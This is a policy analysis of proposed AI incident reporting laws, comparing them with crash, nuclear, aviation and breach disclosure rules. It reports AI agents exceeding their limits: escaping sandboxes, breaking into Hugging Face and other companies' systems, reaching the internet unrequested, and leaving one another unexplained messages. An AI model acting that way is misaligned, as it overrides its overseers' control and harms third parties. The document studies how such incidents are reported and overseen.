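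The events of May raise a further problem because they took place during training. The exclusions in H.R. 9477 and the FRONTIER Act are for evaluations, so they would not apply to training. The Kill Switch Act excludes "structured testing", and training a model is arguably not testing it. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access of May 26 by June 10 but not the break-in at Hugging Face, which the sponsors cannot have intended.

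None of these earlier reports would have reached the public. Outsiders learned of the May warning 92 days later, on August 26, because OpenAI chose to publish it.

### Claude models in three companies' systems

One case may not be representative, so it helps to check the testing exclusions against three others. Merken and Scarcella report that Anthropic's Claude models broke into other companies' systems three times during cybersecurity tests.

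The AI Kill Switch Act would probably exclude all three, for the same reason as OpenAI's attack. The exclusion depends only on whether the event took place during a structured test, so it would apply even though the affected companies had not agreed to take part. The Act would therefore not cover the two cases that best show why Congress might want an incident law.

Under H.R. 9477, the exclusion depends on what the test was designed to elicit. A cybersecurity test is meant to elicit hacking, but normally only of targets the tester has set up. Access to an outside company's systems is unauthorized however the model got there, so Anthropic would probably have had to report it. The exclusion would not have applied if the models were already in production use.

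Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on how the models reached their three victims. If they broke out of a sandbox, the case would be much like OpenAI's. If a test had accidentally left internet access open, and the models attacked the wrong machines while following their instructions, Anthropic could argue that it had misconfigured the test but never lost control. A regulator might reply that control includes knowing whom your model is attacking.

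In an earlier episode in April, KQED reports, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed-off system and then get in touch, and it did. H.R. 9477 would exclude the escape because the researcher requested it, unless it indicated what the model would do in deployment. That seems sensible. But Mythos then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not requested. A good rule would exclude the escape but count the internet access. H.R. 9477 can be read that way because it excludes only behavior that comes "solely" from the evaluation, whereas the Kill Switch Act would exclude both.

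### If a foreign service had stolen the weights

By July 16, Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerabilities that the agents used and publicly disclosed the attack, so secrecy after that date would have protected little. A hypothetical case is needed to show how the rules would work when publication could help an attacker.

On Monday, May 3, 2027, a listed developer confirms that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of an unreleased model. The thieves got in through a flaw in file-transfer software that four other AI developers also use. The software's maker needs until June 2 to fix the flaw. Nobody has been hurt. This scenario again assumes that all the rules are in force.

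The developer would not have to report the theft of weights to California, because SB 53 covers such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. It would not have to report to Homeland Security either, because the Kill Switch Act does not cover theft by people. The reported 72-hour deadline in the Risk Management and Security Act might apply if the theft counts as an imminent threat to national security.

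The FRONTIER Act would require a report by May 6, but the report might be of little use. Unless Commerce had added to the bill's short list of required contents, the developer would not have to mention the flaw, so the department could not warn the four other companies. If Commerce did require a description of the flaw, every state attorney general who had opted in would also receive it. With 30 of them taking part, 31 offices would hold a description of an unfixed security flaw at five AI developers, and a foreign intelligence service could get it by breaching any one of those offices.

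H.R. 9477 works better in this case. Its deadline is later, May 10, but the report must include any known vulnerability and attacker. Commerce could pass this information to the intelligence agencies, and it could probably warn the other four developers because doing so would reduce a national security risk. The bill's secrecy is useful here, since publicly describing the flaw before June 2 would help other hackers exploit it.

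The SEC rule comes closest to fitting the facts. If the company decided on May 3 that the theft was material, it would have to file by May 7. It could ask the Attorney General for a delay, and the Justice Department accepts a flaw without a known remedy as grounds for one. A first delay of 30 days would run until June 6, four days after the fix.

The company might not need the delay, because it could announce the theft on May 7 without disclosing the flaw. OpenAI did something similar on July 21, when it disclosed that the agents had exploited an unknown flaw in software for storing packages but did not name the product, Artifactory, until a week later.

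Even a bare announcement is open to two fair objections. The thieves would learn that someone had noticed them, which could spoil an attempt to watch what they did next. A skilled attacker who learned of the theft might also guess which software to examine. Both seem good reasons to wait some days or weeks, but much weaker reasons to wait after June 2.

Yet neither H.R. 9477 nor the FRONTIER Act would require anyone to announce the theft in June 2027 or later. The public would learn as little from them as it would have learned about Hugging Face, where there was hardly anything left to protect.

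## What has happened where incidents must already be made public?

Several American industries must already make individual failures public, and in one of them the failures involve AI. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and it publishes most of what they send.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

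The current rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Only companies the agency has named have to report, and they have to report only crashes in which the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

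A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of those systems, mostly ones with more than $1,000 of damage, by the 15th of the following month. Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a serious crash.

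The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint is enough, even if the company has not checked the facts. This trigger is broader than any in the AI bills. If it applied to AI developers, a company could not postpone its deadline by saying its engineers never believed an incident had occurred. The drawback is that some first reports are incomplete or wrong.

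NHTSA releases the reports in monthly data files, so the public usually reads about a crash some weeks after the government does. According to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the files name the company and describe the vehicle, the road and the crash, but leave out personal information and the exact day.

Companies can ask to keep only three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The agency decided in advance that nothing else on the form was a trade secret, so it does not have to argue with companies over each field.

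The narrative is the part of a report that explains what happened. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by a trade news site, found that Tesla files about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports and redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. A company that properly requests confidentiality can keep a narrative hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request, however long that takes.

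The unredacted fields have still been useful. By October 15, 2026, Electrek, an open critic of Tesla's redactions, had matched nine of the company's redacted reports to fatal crashes in the news. Public accounts had not linked any of these crashes to driver assistance. In one, in Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live highway lane, and troopers could not explain why it was there. Tesla's report shows that driver assistance was engaged. Investigators and the victim's family would surely want to know that, although it does not prove the system caused the death.

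Tesla also redacted the crash narratives for its robotaxis until May 2026, when it released all 17. The redactions had hidden facts in Tesla's favor as well as embarrassing ones. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a human was driving the car remotely in at least two crashes. One remote operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence.

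### Late and incomplete reports

A published narrative can also mislead. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then moved again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the case in September 2024, records that Cruise gave the agency a video of the whole event the next day. But the company's one-day and ten-day reports did not mention the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on November 3.

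Cruise paid $1.5 million and added missing details to four other reports. The agency could prove the omission because it had the video. An AI developer usually holds all the evidence of what its model did, so an official reading a similar report about an escaped model might have nothing to compare it with.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 reports with potentially concerning delays. Officials could spot the delays because they knew when each crash occurred and when the report arrived. H.R. 9477 does not require the date of the incident, so it would not guarantee the same check.

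The reports have also led to repairs. In May 2026 the agency began investigating Avride, a developer of automated driving systems, after identifying 16 crashes. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to fix software that could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. This is good evidence for mandatory reporting but weak evidence for publication, since the agency could have acted on confidential reports.

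### What crash counts can't show

Publication lets outsiders do their own analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an October 2026 study of how automated vehicles' crashes differ from those of human drivers, took all its data from public government files. Journalists also use the files, as in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

But it is hard to say whether 14 crashes is a lot, because the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. If one company has 14 crashes in 100,000 miles and another has 40 in 10 million, the second has reported more crashes but has a far lower crash rate. The agency warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may also report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call.

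Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people could make the same mistake with AI generally. Regulators collect incident reports to monitor systems, but readers treat the counts as a ranking. A model with more users will produce more failures even if it is no less reliable. The paper cites research on Waymo's robotaxis that avoided part of this problem by using the company's mileage figures, which covered about 7.1 million miles without a human driver. But outsiders then had to rely on data from a company with an interest in the result.

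A public list of AI incidents would therefore need usage figures, such as the number of users or the hours agents had run. As a precedent, Cruise's settlement required the company to report its mileage for each zip code at least every 90 days.

The vehicle rule's short form, broad trigger and limits on redaction could all apply to AI models. But AI incidents are harder to detect, because a crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police report, while a model that copies its own weights may leave traces only in its developer's logs. A published crash report also rarely helps anyone cause another crash, so experience with the vehicle rule is little evidence of whether publicity about AI incidents would help attackers.

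### Nuclear plants: fast public notices, secret security details

Nuclear regulators have had to deal with that fear directly. Operators of power reactors must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within hours of many kinds of events. The table combines *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* with a separate security rule, both from the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

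| Event | Latest time to notify the NRC |
|---|---|
| The site starts a security response to an actual or imminent attack | 15 minutes |
| The operator declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| The plant has to shut down under its technical specifications | 4 hours |
| The operator plans a news release about a health or safety event | 4 hours |
| The plant's condition, including its main safety barriers, is seriously degraded | 8 hours |

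Lochbaum (2013) explains in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* that the NRC posts new event notices on its website every working morning. Its archive, *Event Notification Reports*, goes back to 1999. If an operator reports a forced shutdown on a Tuesday evening, anyone can normally read about it on Wednesday.

The AI bills would be better if they treated tests the way the nuclear rule does. Operators need not report the activation of certain safety systems if it was "part of a pre-planned sequence during testing", but they must report an unplanned activation even if it happens during a test. Applied to AI, that wording would exclude a model's expected behavior in an evaluation but include its escape onto the internet. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes everything that happens in a structured test.

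The rule also requires operators to keep reporting during an event, including on plant behavior "that is not understood". An AI company could likewise tell the government on the first day that its agents were leaving one another messages it did not understand.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats security information differently. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, it has withheld details that terrorists could use, as its *Withholding of Sensitive Information* explains. In 2023 it carried out 184 security inspections at power plants and certain fuel facilities, 18 of which included simulated attacks. The NRC published a report on the inspections but withheld the details of any weaknesses its inspectors found.

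Nuclear plant operators have complained about the burden of fast notices. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to drop immediate notices for events that are not emergencies. It argued that they distracted key staff and duplicated what operators already told government inspectors at each plant. All eleven comments that fully supported the request came from the institute and plant operators, according to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021).

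One commenter said that words such as "seriously" and "significantly" led to strenuous arguments about what to report. Another estimated that each operator does 30 to 40 evaluations a year that don't lead to a report. AI developers would probably have more such arguments, because a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to apply than a reactor's technical specifications.

The commission agreed to review each requirement but rejected the claim of duplication, because operators' calls to the inspectors are voluntary. It also said it had to keep the notices public. It has since drafted a change to the rule, and NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* assesses that change.

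The comments also give some reason to doubt that many people read the notices. Two private citizens told the commission that they did not regularly review them but thought the information was worth keeping public. Industry commenters preferred the fuller reports that operators file within 60 days, because a first notice contains too little to act on.

It is hard to measure whether posting the notices has made reactors safer, because every operating power reactor in the country follows the same rule, which leaves no comparison group. The nuclear case does show that an agency can publish safety events within a day or so, for decades, while keeping security details secret. Separating safety information from security details would be harder for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of both safety and security, and how the agents got out was the most useful information for other developers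 and also for an attacker.

### Data-breach letters and identity theft

Data-breach laws are easier to study because states adopted them in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares identity theft reported to the FTC between 2002 and 2009 in states with and without a law. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

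The effect is modest and has at least two possible explanations. People who receive a letter can freeze their credit or watch their bank accounts, and companies may protect their data better to avoid sending such letters. An AI disclosure law could also motivate companies to improve their security, but it often wouldn't help members of the public protect themselves. A person who reads that a foreign government has stolen a model's weights can do little about it. Other developers can check their own systems if the notice includes enough detail.

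One badly drafted exception can also make a disclosure law much less effective, as the loophole for encrypted data in breach laws showed.

### What investors learn

Before the SEC's four-day rule, companies had more choice about disclosing cyberattacks, and they withheld some of them. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies announced with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month of discovery, share prices fell by about 0.7 percent for the announced attacks and about 3.6 percent for the withheld ones.

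Part of that gap may be a penalty for secrecy. But the researchers concluded that companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt share prices more even if the companies had disclosed them. If AI developers behave the same way, the incidents they volunteer will be milder than those they withhold. OpenAI's record in 2026 only partly fits this pattern, since the attack it announced, on Hugging Face, was more serious than the website hijacking it kept quiet about.

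The SEC rule took away some of this discretion in December 2023, but a company still decides whether an attack is material. If it wrongly considers an attack immaterial, it files nothing, which makes it hard to measure how well the rule works.

Early on, some companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents they had not found to be material, and an SEC official worried that investors would confuse these with material ones. An AI law with a low threshold for disclosure could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If developers announced every time a coding agent tried a password it found in a file, few readers would notice the important announcements.

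### Software flaws: faster patches and earlier attacks

The best evidence on whether publicity helps attackers comes from software. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a program, the maker comes under pressure to fix it, but criminals also learn where to look.

Publicly disclosing software flaws speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws.

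In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers set out as bait. On average, flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a company released a patch for a previously unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. A likely reason is that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and many users are slow to install it.

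Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws published in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks and spread them to more targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. An earlier attack can do more harm because fewer people have installed the fix.

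These results support briefly delaying disclosure while engineers repair a flaw. They give weaker support for hiding that an incident took place, because the researchers studied the publication of flaws rather than bare announcements of incidents. An attacker would learn much less from a notice like OpenAI's first one, which did not name the flawed product, than from a typical published vulnerability.

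The pressure to release patches may also be less useful when a model is stolen. A software maker can send its customers a fix for a flaw, but nobody can patch a stolen copy of a model. Publicity about a theft could push the developer to protect its next model and other developers to check their defenses, but it would do nothing about the copy the thief already has.

### Aviation's confidential reports

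Aviation has the best-known confidential alternative, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to describe mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize people for accidental violations they report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

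NASA publishes many of the reports from its confidential aviation reporting system, without names, in a database that anyone can search. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates major accidents and publishes its findings. Aviation is therefore not a complete precedent for keeping all AI incident reports from the public.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people trust the system. The total doesn't show how much confidentiality contributed to it, because air traffic has grown since the system began in 1976 and filing a report has become easier. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports of a particular mistake may mean only that more people have started reporting it.

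Denmark provides a clearer comparison. In 2001 its parliament protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported and exempted their reports from public-records requests. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because both changes were made at once, nobody can say how much of the increase came from secrecy and how much from the protection against punishment, but the increase is still strong evidence that people report far more when they feel safe.

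Confidentiality alone did not persuade many American railroads to join their industry's version of the system. For AI, Croxton and colleagues proposed giving contributors earlier or fuller access to everyone else's reports, so that a company would lose something by staying out. They also pointed out that public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on press reports and probably capture a small fraction of incidents.

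Aviation's system also protects individuals, whereas the confidentiality clauses in the AI bills protect companies. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude may be admitting a mistake that nobody else noticed. In an AI company, the engineer who notices a problem and the executive who decides whether to report it are often different people. The hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed would have let engineers contact the government themselves, and only the hub's staff would have known their names.

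## Should the public be told promptly?

Almost everyone in this debate thinks AI developers should tell someone about a serious incident. People disagree about whether the public should be told as well as the government, and whether it should be told within days or weeks or only given a yearly total. The case for prompt publication therefore depends on what it would add to a confidential report the government already has.

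### Warning victims the developer cannot identify

People can protect themselves from an incident only if they know about it. Senators Britt, Schatz, Lankford and Coons made a version of this argument in December 2025, in letters to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two makers of companion chatbots. They wanted better "public self-reporting" so that families, teachers and policymakers could decide when to use the products, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), published by Britt's office.

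The senators were reacting mainly to reports of chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves. A parent who reads such a report can take the chatbot away. The argument applies only partly to national security, because few people can do anything about stolen model weights.

Prompt public disclosure works best when a model has broken into other people's computers and the developer doesn't know whose. Suppose an escaped agent has used stolen passwords to enter systems at 40 companies, and the developer can identify 31 of them from its logs. The developer can call those 31, but the other nine will know to check their records only if someone makes a public announcement. This could happen, since OpenAI took a week to add four other services to its account of the Hugging Face attack.

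An agency such as CISA could instead send technical details privately to security teams. That would reach a bank, but probably not a ten-person company that has never heard from CISA. So the public needs warnings about break-ins with unknown victims, but has much less need for them when a test reveals a dangerous capability.

### When the agency would also prefer silence

A developer that announces an incident risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organizations told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". OpenAI's silence about the German website in May fits that complaint.

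A mandatory confidential report would solve part of this problem, because the company could no longer keep the incident to itself. Even campaigners for openness often want information to go to officials first. An October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation would give federal officials a closer look at how developers use AI to build new models by requiring developers to disclose it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

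But officials can have their own reasons to keep quiet. The Commerce Department might have received a warning about the same flaw six months earlier and done nothing. The Pentagon might depend on the model. An agency might be among the victims. Nextgov reported in a September headline that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education website.

Inspectors general and congressional committees exist to catch such failures, as defenders of confidentiality can point out, but they can do so only if they know there is something to ask about. A two-sentence public notice would let anyone ask the department when it learned of the incident and what it did next. This is probably the most important benefit of publication, because even a detailed secret report cannot provide it.

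Some advocates support both kinds of disclosure. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the coalition letter, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had already praised Rep. Nathaniel Moran's confidential reporting bill in June. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by Moran's office, Steinhauser argues that leaders need to hear about risks early enough to respond "before incidents become bigger threats".

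### What Congress and voters need to know

The sponsor of H.R. 9477 called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", Merken and Scarcella report. As drafted, it would alert only people inside the government. According to the coalition letter, neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do or whether companies keep their safety commitments. Voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a risk they don't know about, and under Moran's bill neither could most members of Congress.

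Congress oversees the intelligence agencies through secret briefings, so secrecy and oversight can coexist. A legislator drafting a law needs a reliable record of many incidents more than prompt news of one. Prompt news can also mislead, because a model's escape that harmed nobody may get more attention than a less dramatic theft of model weights.

For most lawmaking, an accurate account after three months would be at least as useful as a rough one after three days. Speed matters when a decision is imminent. If a model escaped in October of an election year, or a week before a vote on overriding state AI laws, an account published three months later would come too late to affect the election or the vote. The democratic argument therefore supports eventual publication in nearly every case, but prompt publication in only a few.

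### Does publicity make developers more careful?

If developers must publicly announce every sandbox escape, they have a reason to build better sandboxes. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety. The industry group TechNet also expects federal transparency rules to foster public trust. The Bloomberg Government article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 76 percent of Americans thought they could trust AI only sometimes or hardly ever.

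Climate reporting offers some evidence. In a November 2026 ruling, a federal appeals court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut companies' own greenhouse gas emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). That is close to the effect of data-breach laws on identity theft.

Emissions are an easier case than AI incidents, though. Every large company produces some each year and can calculate much of the total from its fuel and electricity bills. Escapes are rarer and depend partly on luck, so a careless developer might go two years without one. A developer could also lower its count by failing to notice escapes.

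Liability could create a similar incentive without publicity. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Chris Murphy (D-Conn.) introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). But liability would work better with public notice, because a victim cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about, or sue the right company if it does not know whose model was responsible.

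### What an announcement could teach an attacker

The sponsors of H.R. 9477 have given little public reasoning for its secrecy. Moran's announcement mentions protections for "sensitive, classified, and security-relevant information" but doesn't explain why the fact that an incident occurred needs the same protection as the details.

A stronger argument against telling the public promptly is that the announcement can itself be dangerous. If a company announced that an unreleased model could break into the software that runs power grids, foreign spies would learn which weights were worth stealing, even if the company left out the technical details.

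OpenAI took that risk in August with its announcement about Astra's hacking ability, but it was strengthening its security at the time. A developer with weaker defenses might have good reason to wait until they had improved.

The objection is much weaker for an escape that has ended, since announcing only that it happened reveals no flaw to exploit. The danger also usually fades with time, but the U.S. House text of H.R. 9477 sets no end date for secrecy, so the exemption would still apply years after engineers had fixed the problem.

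### First accounts that turn out to be wrong

Early mistakes do more harm in a public notice than in a confidential report. An inaccurate notice can move a share price or, if the company blames a foreign government, cause a diplomatic dispute.

Hugging Face's notice of July 16 shows how a company can limit this danger. Even a reasonable guess about which model was behind the attack might have been wrong. The company said that it did not know, so it had no false accusation to withdraw when OpenAI came forward.

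A law could require the same restraint. The public notice would include only what the company had confirmed, list the main things it did not know, and name no suspects. If a stated fact proved false, the company would have to publish a correction in the same place. Some notices would then say very little, perhaps only a sentence about unauthorized internet access and a promise to investigate. Even so, customers would know about the incident and could ask questions.

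### Companies that stop looking for trouble

Suppose two developers train similar models. One pays engineers to read its agents' logs and finds twelve escapes in a year. The other keeps few logs and finds one. If both must publish these incidents, the careful company looks twelve times as dangerous. It would be tempted to cut back its monitoring, and a law that covers only incidents a company knows about or reasonably believes happened would not clearly stop it.

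Croxton and colleagues proposed a confidential reporting hub through the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, mainly to address companies' fear of exposure. They ask whether a developer that found a new dangerous capability would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or "quietly patch it up before release". To encourage companies to report confidentially, the reporting form would require very little information but leave room for much more. The hub's staff would try to limit retaliation against companies that came forward. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

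Bills like Hawley and Murphy's make this fear more reasonable, because an honest announcement could lead to a prosecution. Some free-market critics already think disclosure laws invite lawsuits. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would open "further avenues for litigation". That bill concerns training data and model testing, but plaintiffs' lawyers would be at least as interested in a public list of break-ins.

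A law could partly separate publicity from punishment by requiring that an incident be made public while keeping the company's report out of court. Victims who learn whose model attacked them could still look for other evidence, and H.R. 9477 would allow them to use it. That is a benefit of disclosure for people with good claims.

Keeping reports confidential doesn't remove the temptation to avoid looking for incidents, because a developer may still expect Commerce to restrict its exports after a bad report. Requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs would address the problem more directly. Without such a requirement, this temptation is the most serious practical objection to prompt publication, because the law could leave everyone knowing less than before. It is a weaker argument for complete secrecy. Even Croxton and colleagues wanted the hub to share as much data as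 possible with the public, leaving out sensitive details.

### Trade secrets and classified work

Companies also worry that disclosure would give valuable information to competitors. Elon Musk's xAI made this argument in a lawsuit challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI called the requirement a "per se" taking of its property, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

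The trial judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. An incident notice should be easier to defend, because training data helps determine how good a model is, whereas news of an escape gives a competitor almost no information about how to build one. Rep. Beyer, a sponsor of the federal transparency bill, said companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce", and a short notice would not require them to.

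A full report, however, might describe a monitoring system that took years to develop. The FRONTIER Act lets a company redact its published documents if it explains the redaction and, under the U.S. Congress text, sends the government an unredacted copy. The government can then check whether the redacted material is secret or just embarrassing.

Classified work is harder to protect by redaction. If an intelligence agency secretly uses a model to translate intercepted messages, a notice that mentions "a government customer" may be enough to expose the program. Public disclosure should probably wait in such a case, perhaps for years. Officials and members of Congress with the right clearances could receive the report immediately.

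### Too many notices

Under a definition as broad as H.R. 9477's, 12 developers might each have five reportable events a week. Publishing every event would produce 3,120 notices a year, and few people would read the important ones.

The simplest solution is for companies to report a broad range of incidents to the government, which needs many small cases to find patterns, and to publish only a narrow range, such as thefts of model weights, access to outsiders' systems, and deaths. Common definitions would also help, and H.R. 9333, the voluntary reporting bill described in the House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would support work on them.

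Companies would still have to spend money deciding which list an incident belonged on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that people should not treat transparency as an "additional burden", because AI needs public trust to succeed. That may be true of the industry, but a small developer would have to pay lawyers to classify its incidents, and a narrow public list would keep that cost down.

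### Forced publication as compelled speech

A court might block a publication duty even if it were good policy. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have this protection too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws:

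- **Strict scrutiny:** The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny:** For commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. This test comes from a Supreme Court case called *Central Hudson*.
- ***Zauderer* review:** For "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures, the law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

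The outcome therefore depends heavily on which test the judge chooses, and courts have become less willing to apply the easiest one. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace the change to *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the first case in this table.

| Court and year | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2018 (*NIFLA v. Becerra*) | Crisis pregnancy centers had to make disclosures about their services | Struck down, because abortion is controversial |
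| Ninth Circuit, 2019 | Shops had to warn customers about radiation from cell phones | Upheld under *Zauderer* |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 (*X Corp. v. Bonta*) | Social media companies had to report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
| Ninth Circuit, after *NIFLA* | Online services had to assess risks to children and explain how they reduced them | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
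| California federal court, March 2026 (AB 2013) | AI developers must summarize their training data | Allowed for now under intermediate scrutiny |

The most useful recent ruling for AI law concerns the climate. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business groups had challenged two California laws, which opponents said would impose massive costs, according to Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. The court divided the disclosures in three:

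- A company's emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys are probably acceptable subjects for mandatory disclosure, because they are facts about the company that matter to investors.
- The emissions of its suppliers and customers are probably not, because they concern other people's conduct and are hard to report accurately.
- An assessment of how climate change threatens its business is probably not, because it requires predictions and value judgments on a contested subject.

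Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) stresses that the ruling was preliminary. The court decided only who was likely to win, and WilmerHale expects further review.

Two versions of an AI incident notice show why the distinction matters. Suppose a law makes a developer publish this sentence:

> On March 1, one of our models copied its weights to a server outside our network.

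That is a fact about the company's own operations, and investors would want to know it. It should have a good chance of surviving. Now suppose the law makes the company add this:

> The incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

This is a prediction that many engineers would dispute, and it resembles the climate assessment that the court rejected. Yet the definitions of deception in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both depend on almost exactly that judgment. The definitions pose less of a legal problem while the reports are confidential, but a court might strike down a law that made the company's reasons public. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures to products and how companies develop or use them.

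Two kinds of notice would be harder to defend. If a customer modified a model and used it in an attack, the developer would be describing someone else's conduct, as a company does when it reports its suppliers' emissions. If an internal model never became a product, consumers could not use the notice to decide what to buy, so the government might have to defend the notice by its value to investors.

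The government could claim a very strong interest in national security, but that interest could also weigh against publication. A company could argue that a confidential report to Commerce would serve the same purpose while compelling less speech. The government's best answer would be that a confidential report cannot warn unknown victims or show the public whether Commerce did its job.

Law360 reports that in the lawsuit over AB 2013, xAI accused California of viewpoint discrimination, partly because the state treats training data for military and security models as more deserving of secrecy than data for creative-writing models. Most incident laws would need some exception for national security, so a ruling for xAI on this point could make them harder to write.

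On March 4, 2026, the trial judge refused to suspend AB 2013 but thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A broad ruling in its favor could also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

Several groups have filed briefs on California's side. A brief in *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argues that commercial speech covers more than offers to sell, and that the court should apply *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building these systems should not decide what the public learns about them. MacKenzie told Transformer that xAI will probably lose, but a win would have very large consequences.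 The *Sanchez* ruling makes a total win for xAI look less likely because it let California require at least some factual disclosures.

### How far three compromises would help

Legislators could combine publicity and secrecy in several ways. The table compares three of them against the objections.

| Objection | Short public notice, full secret report | Delay approved by an official | Protection for good-faith reporters |
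|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn something useful | Mostly met, except when the fact itself is dangerous | Met while the delay lasts | Not met |
| Early accounts are wrong | Partly met | Partly met | Protects the company, not misled readers |
| Companies stop looking | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
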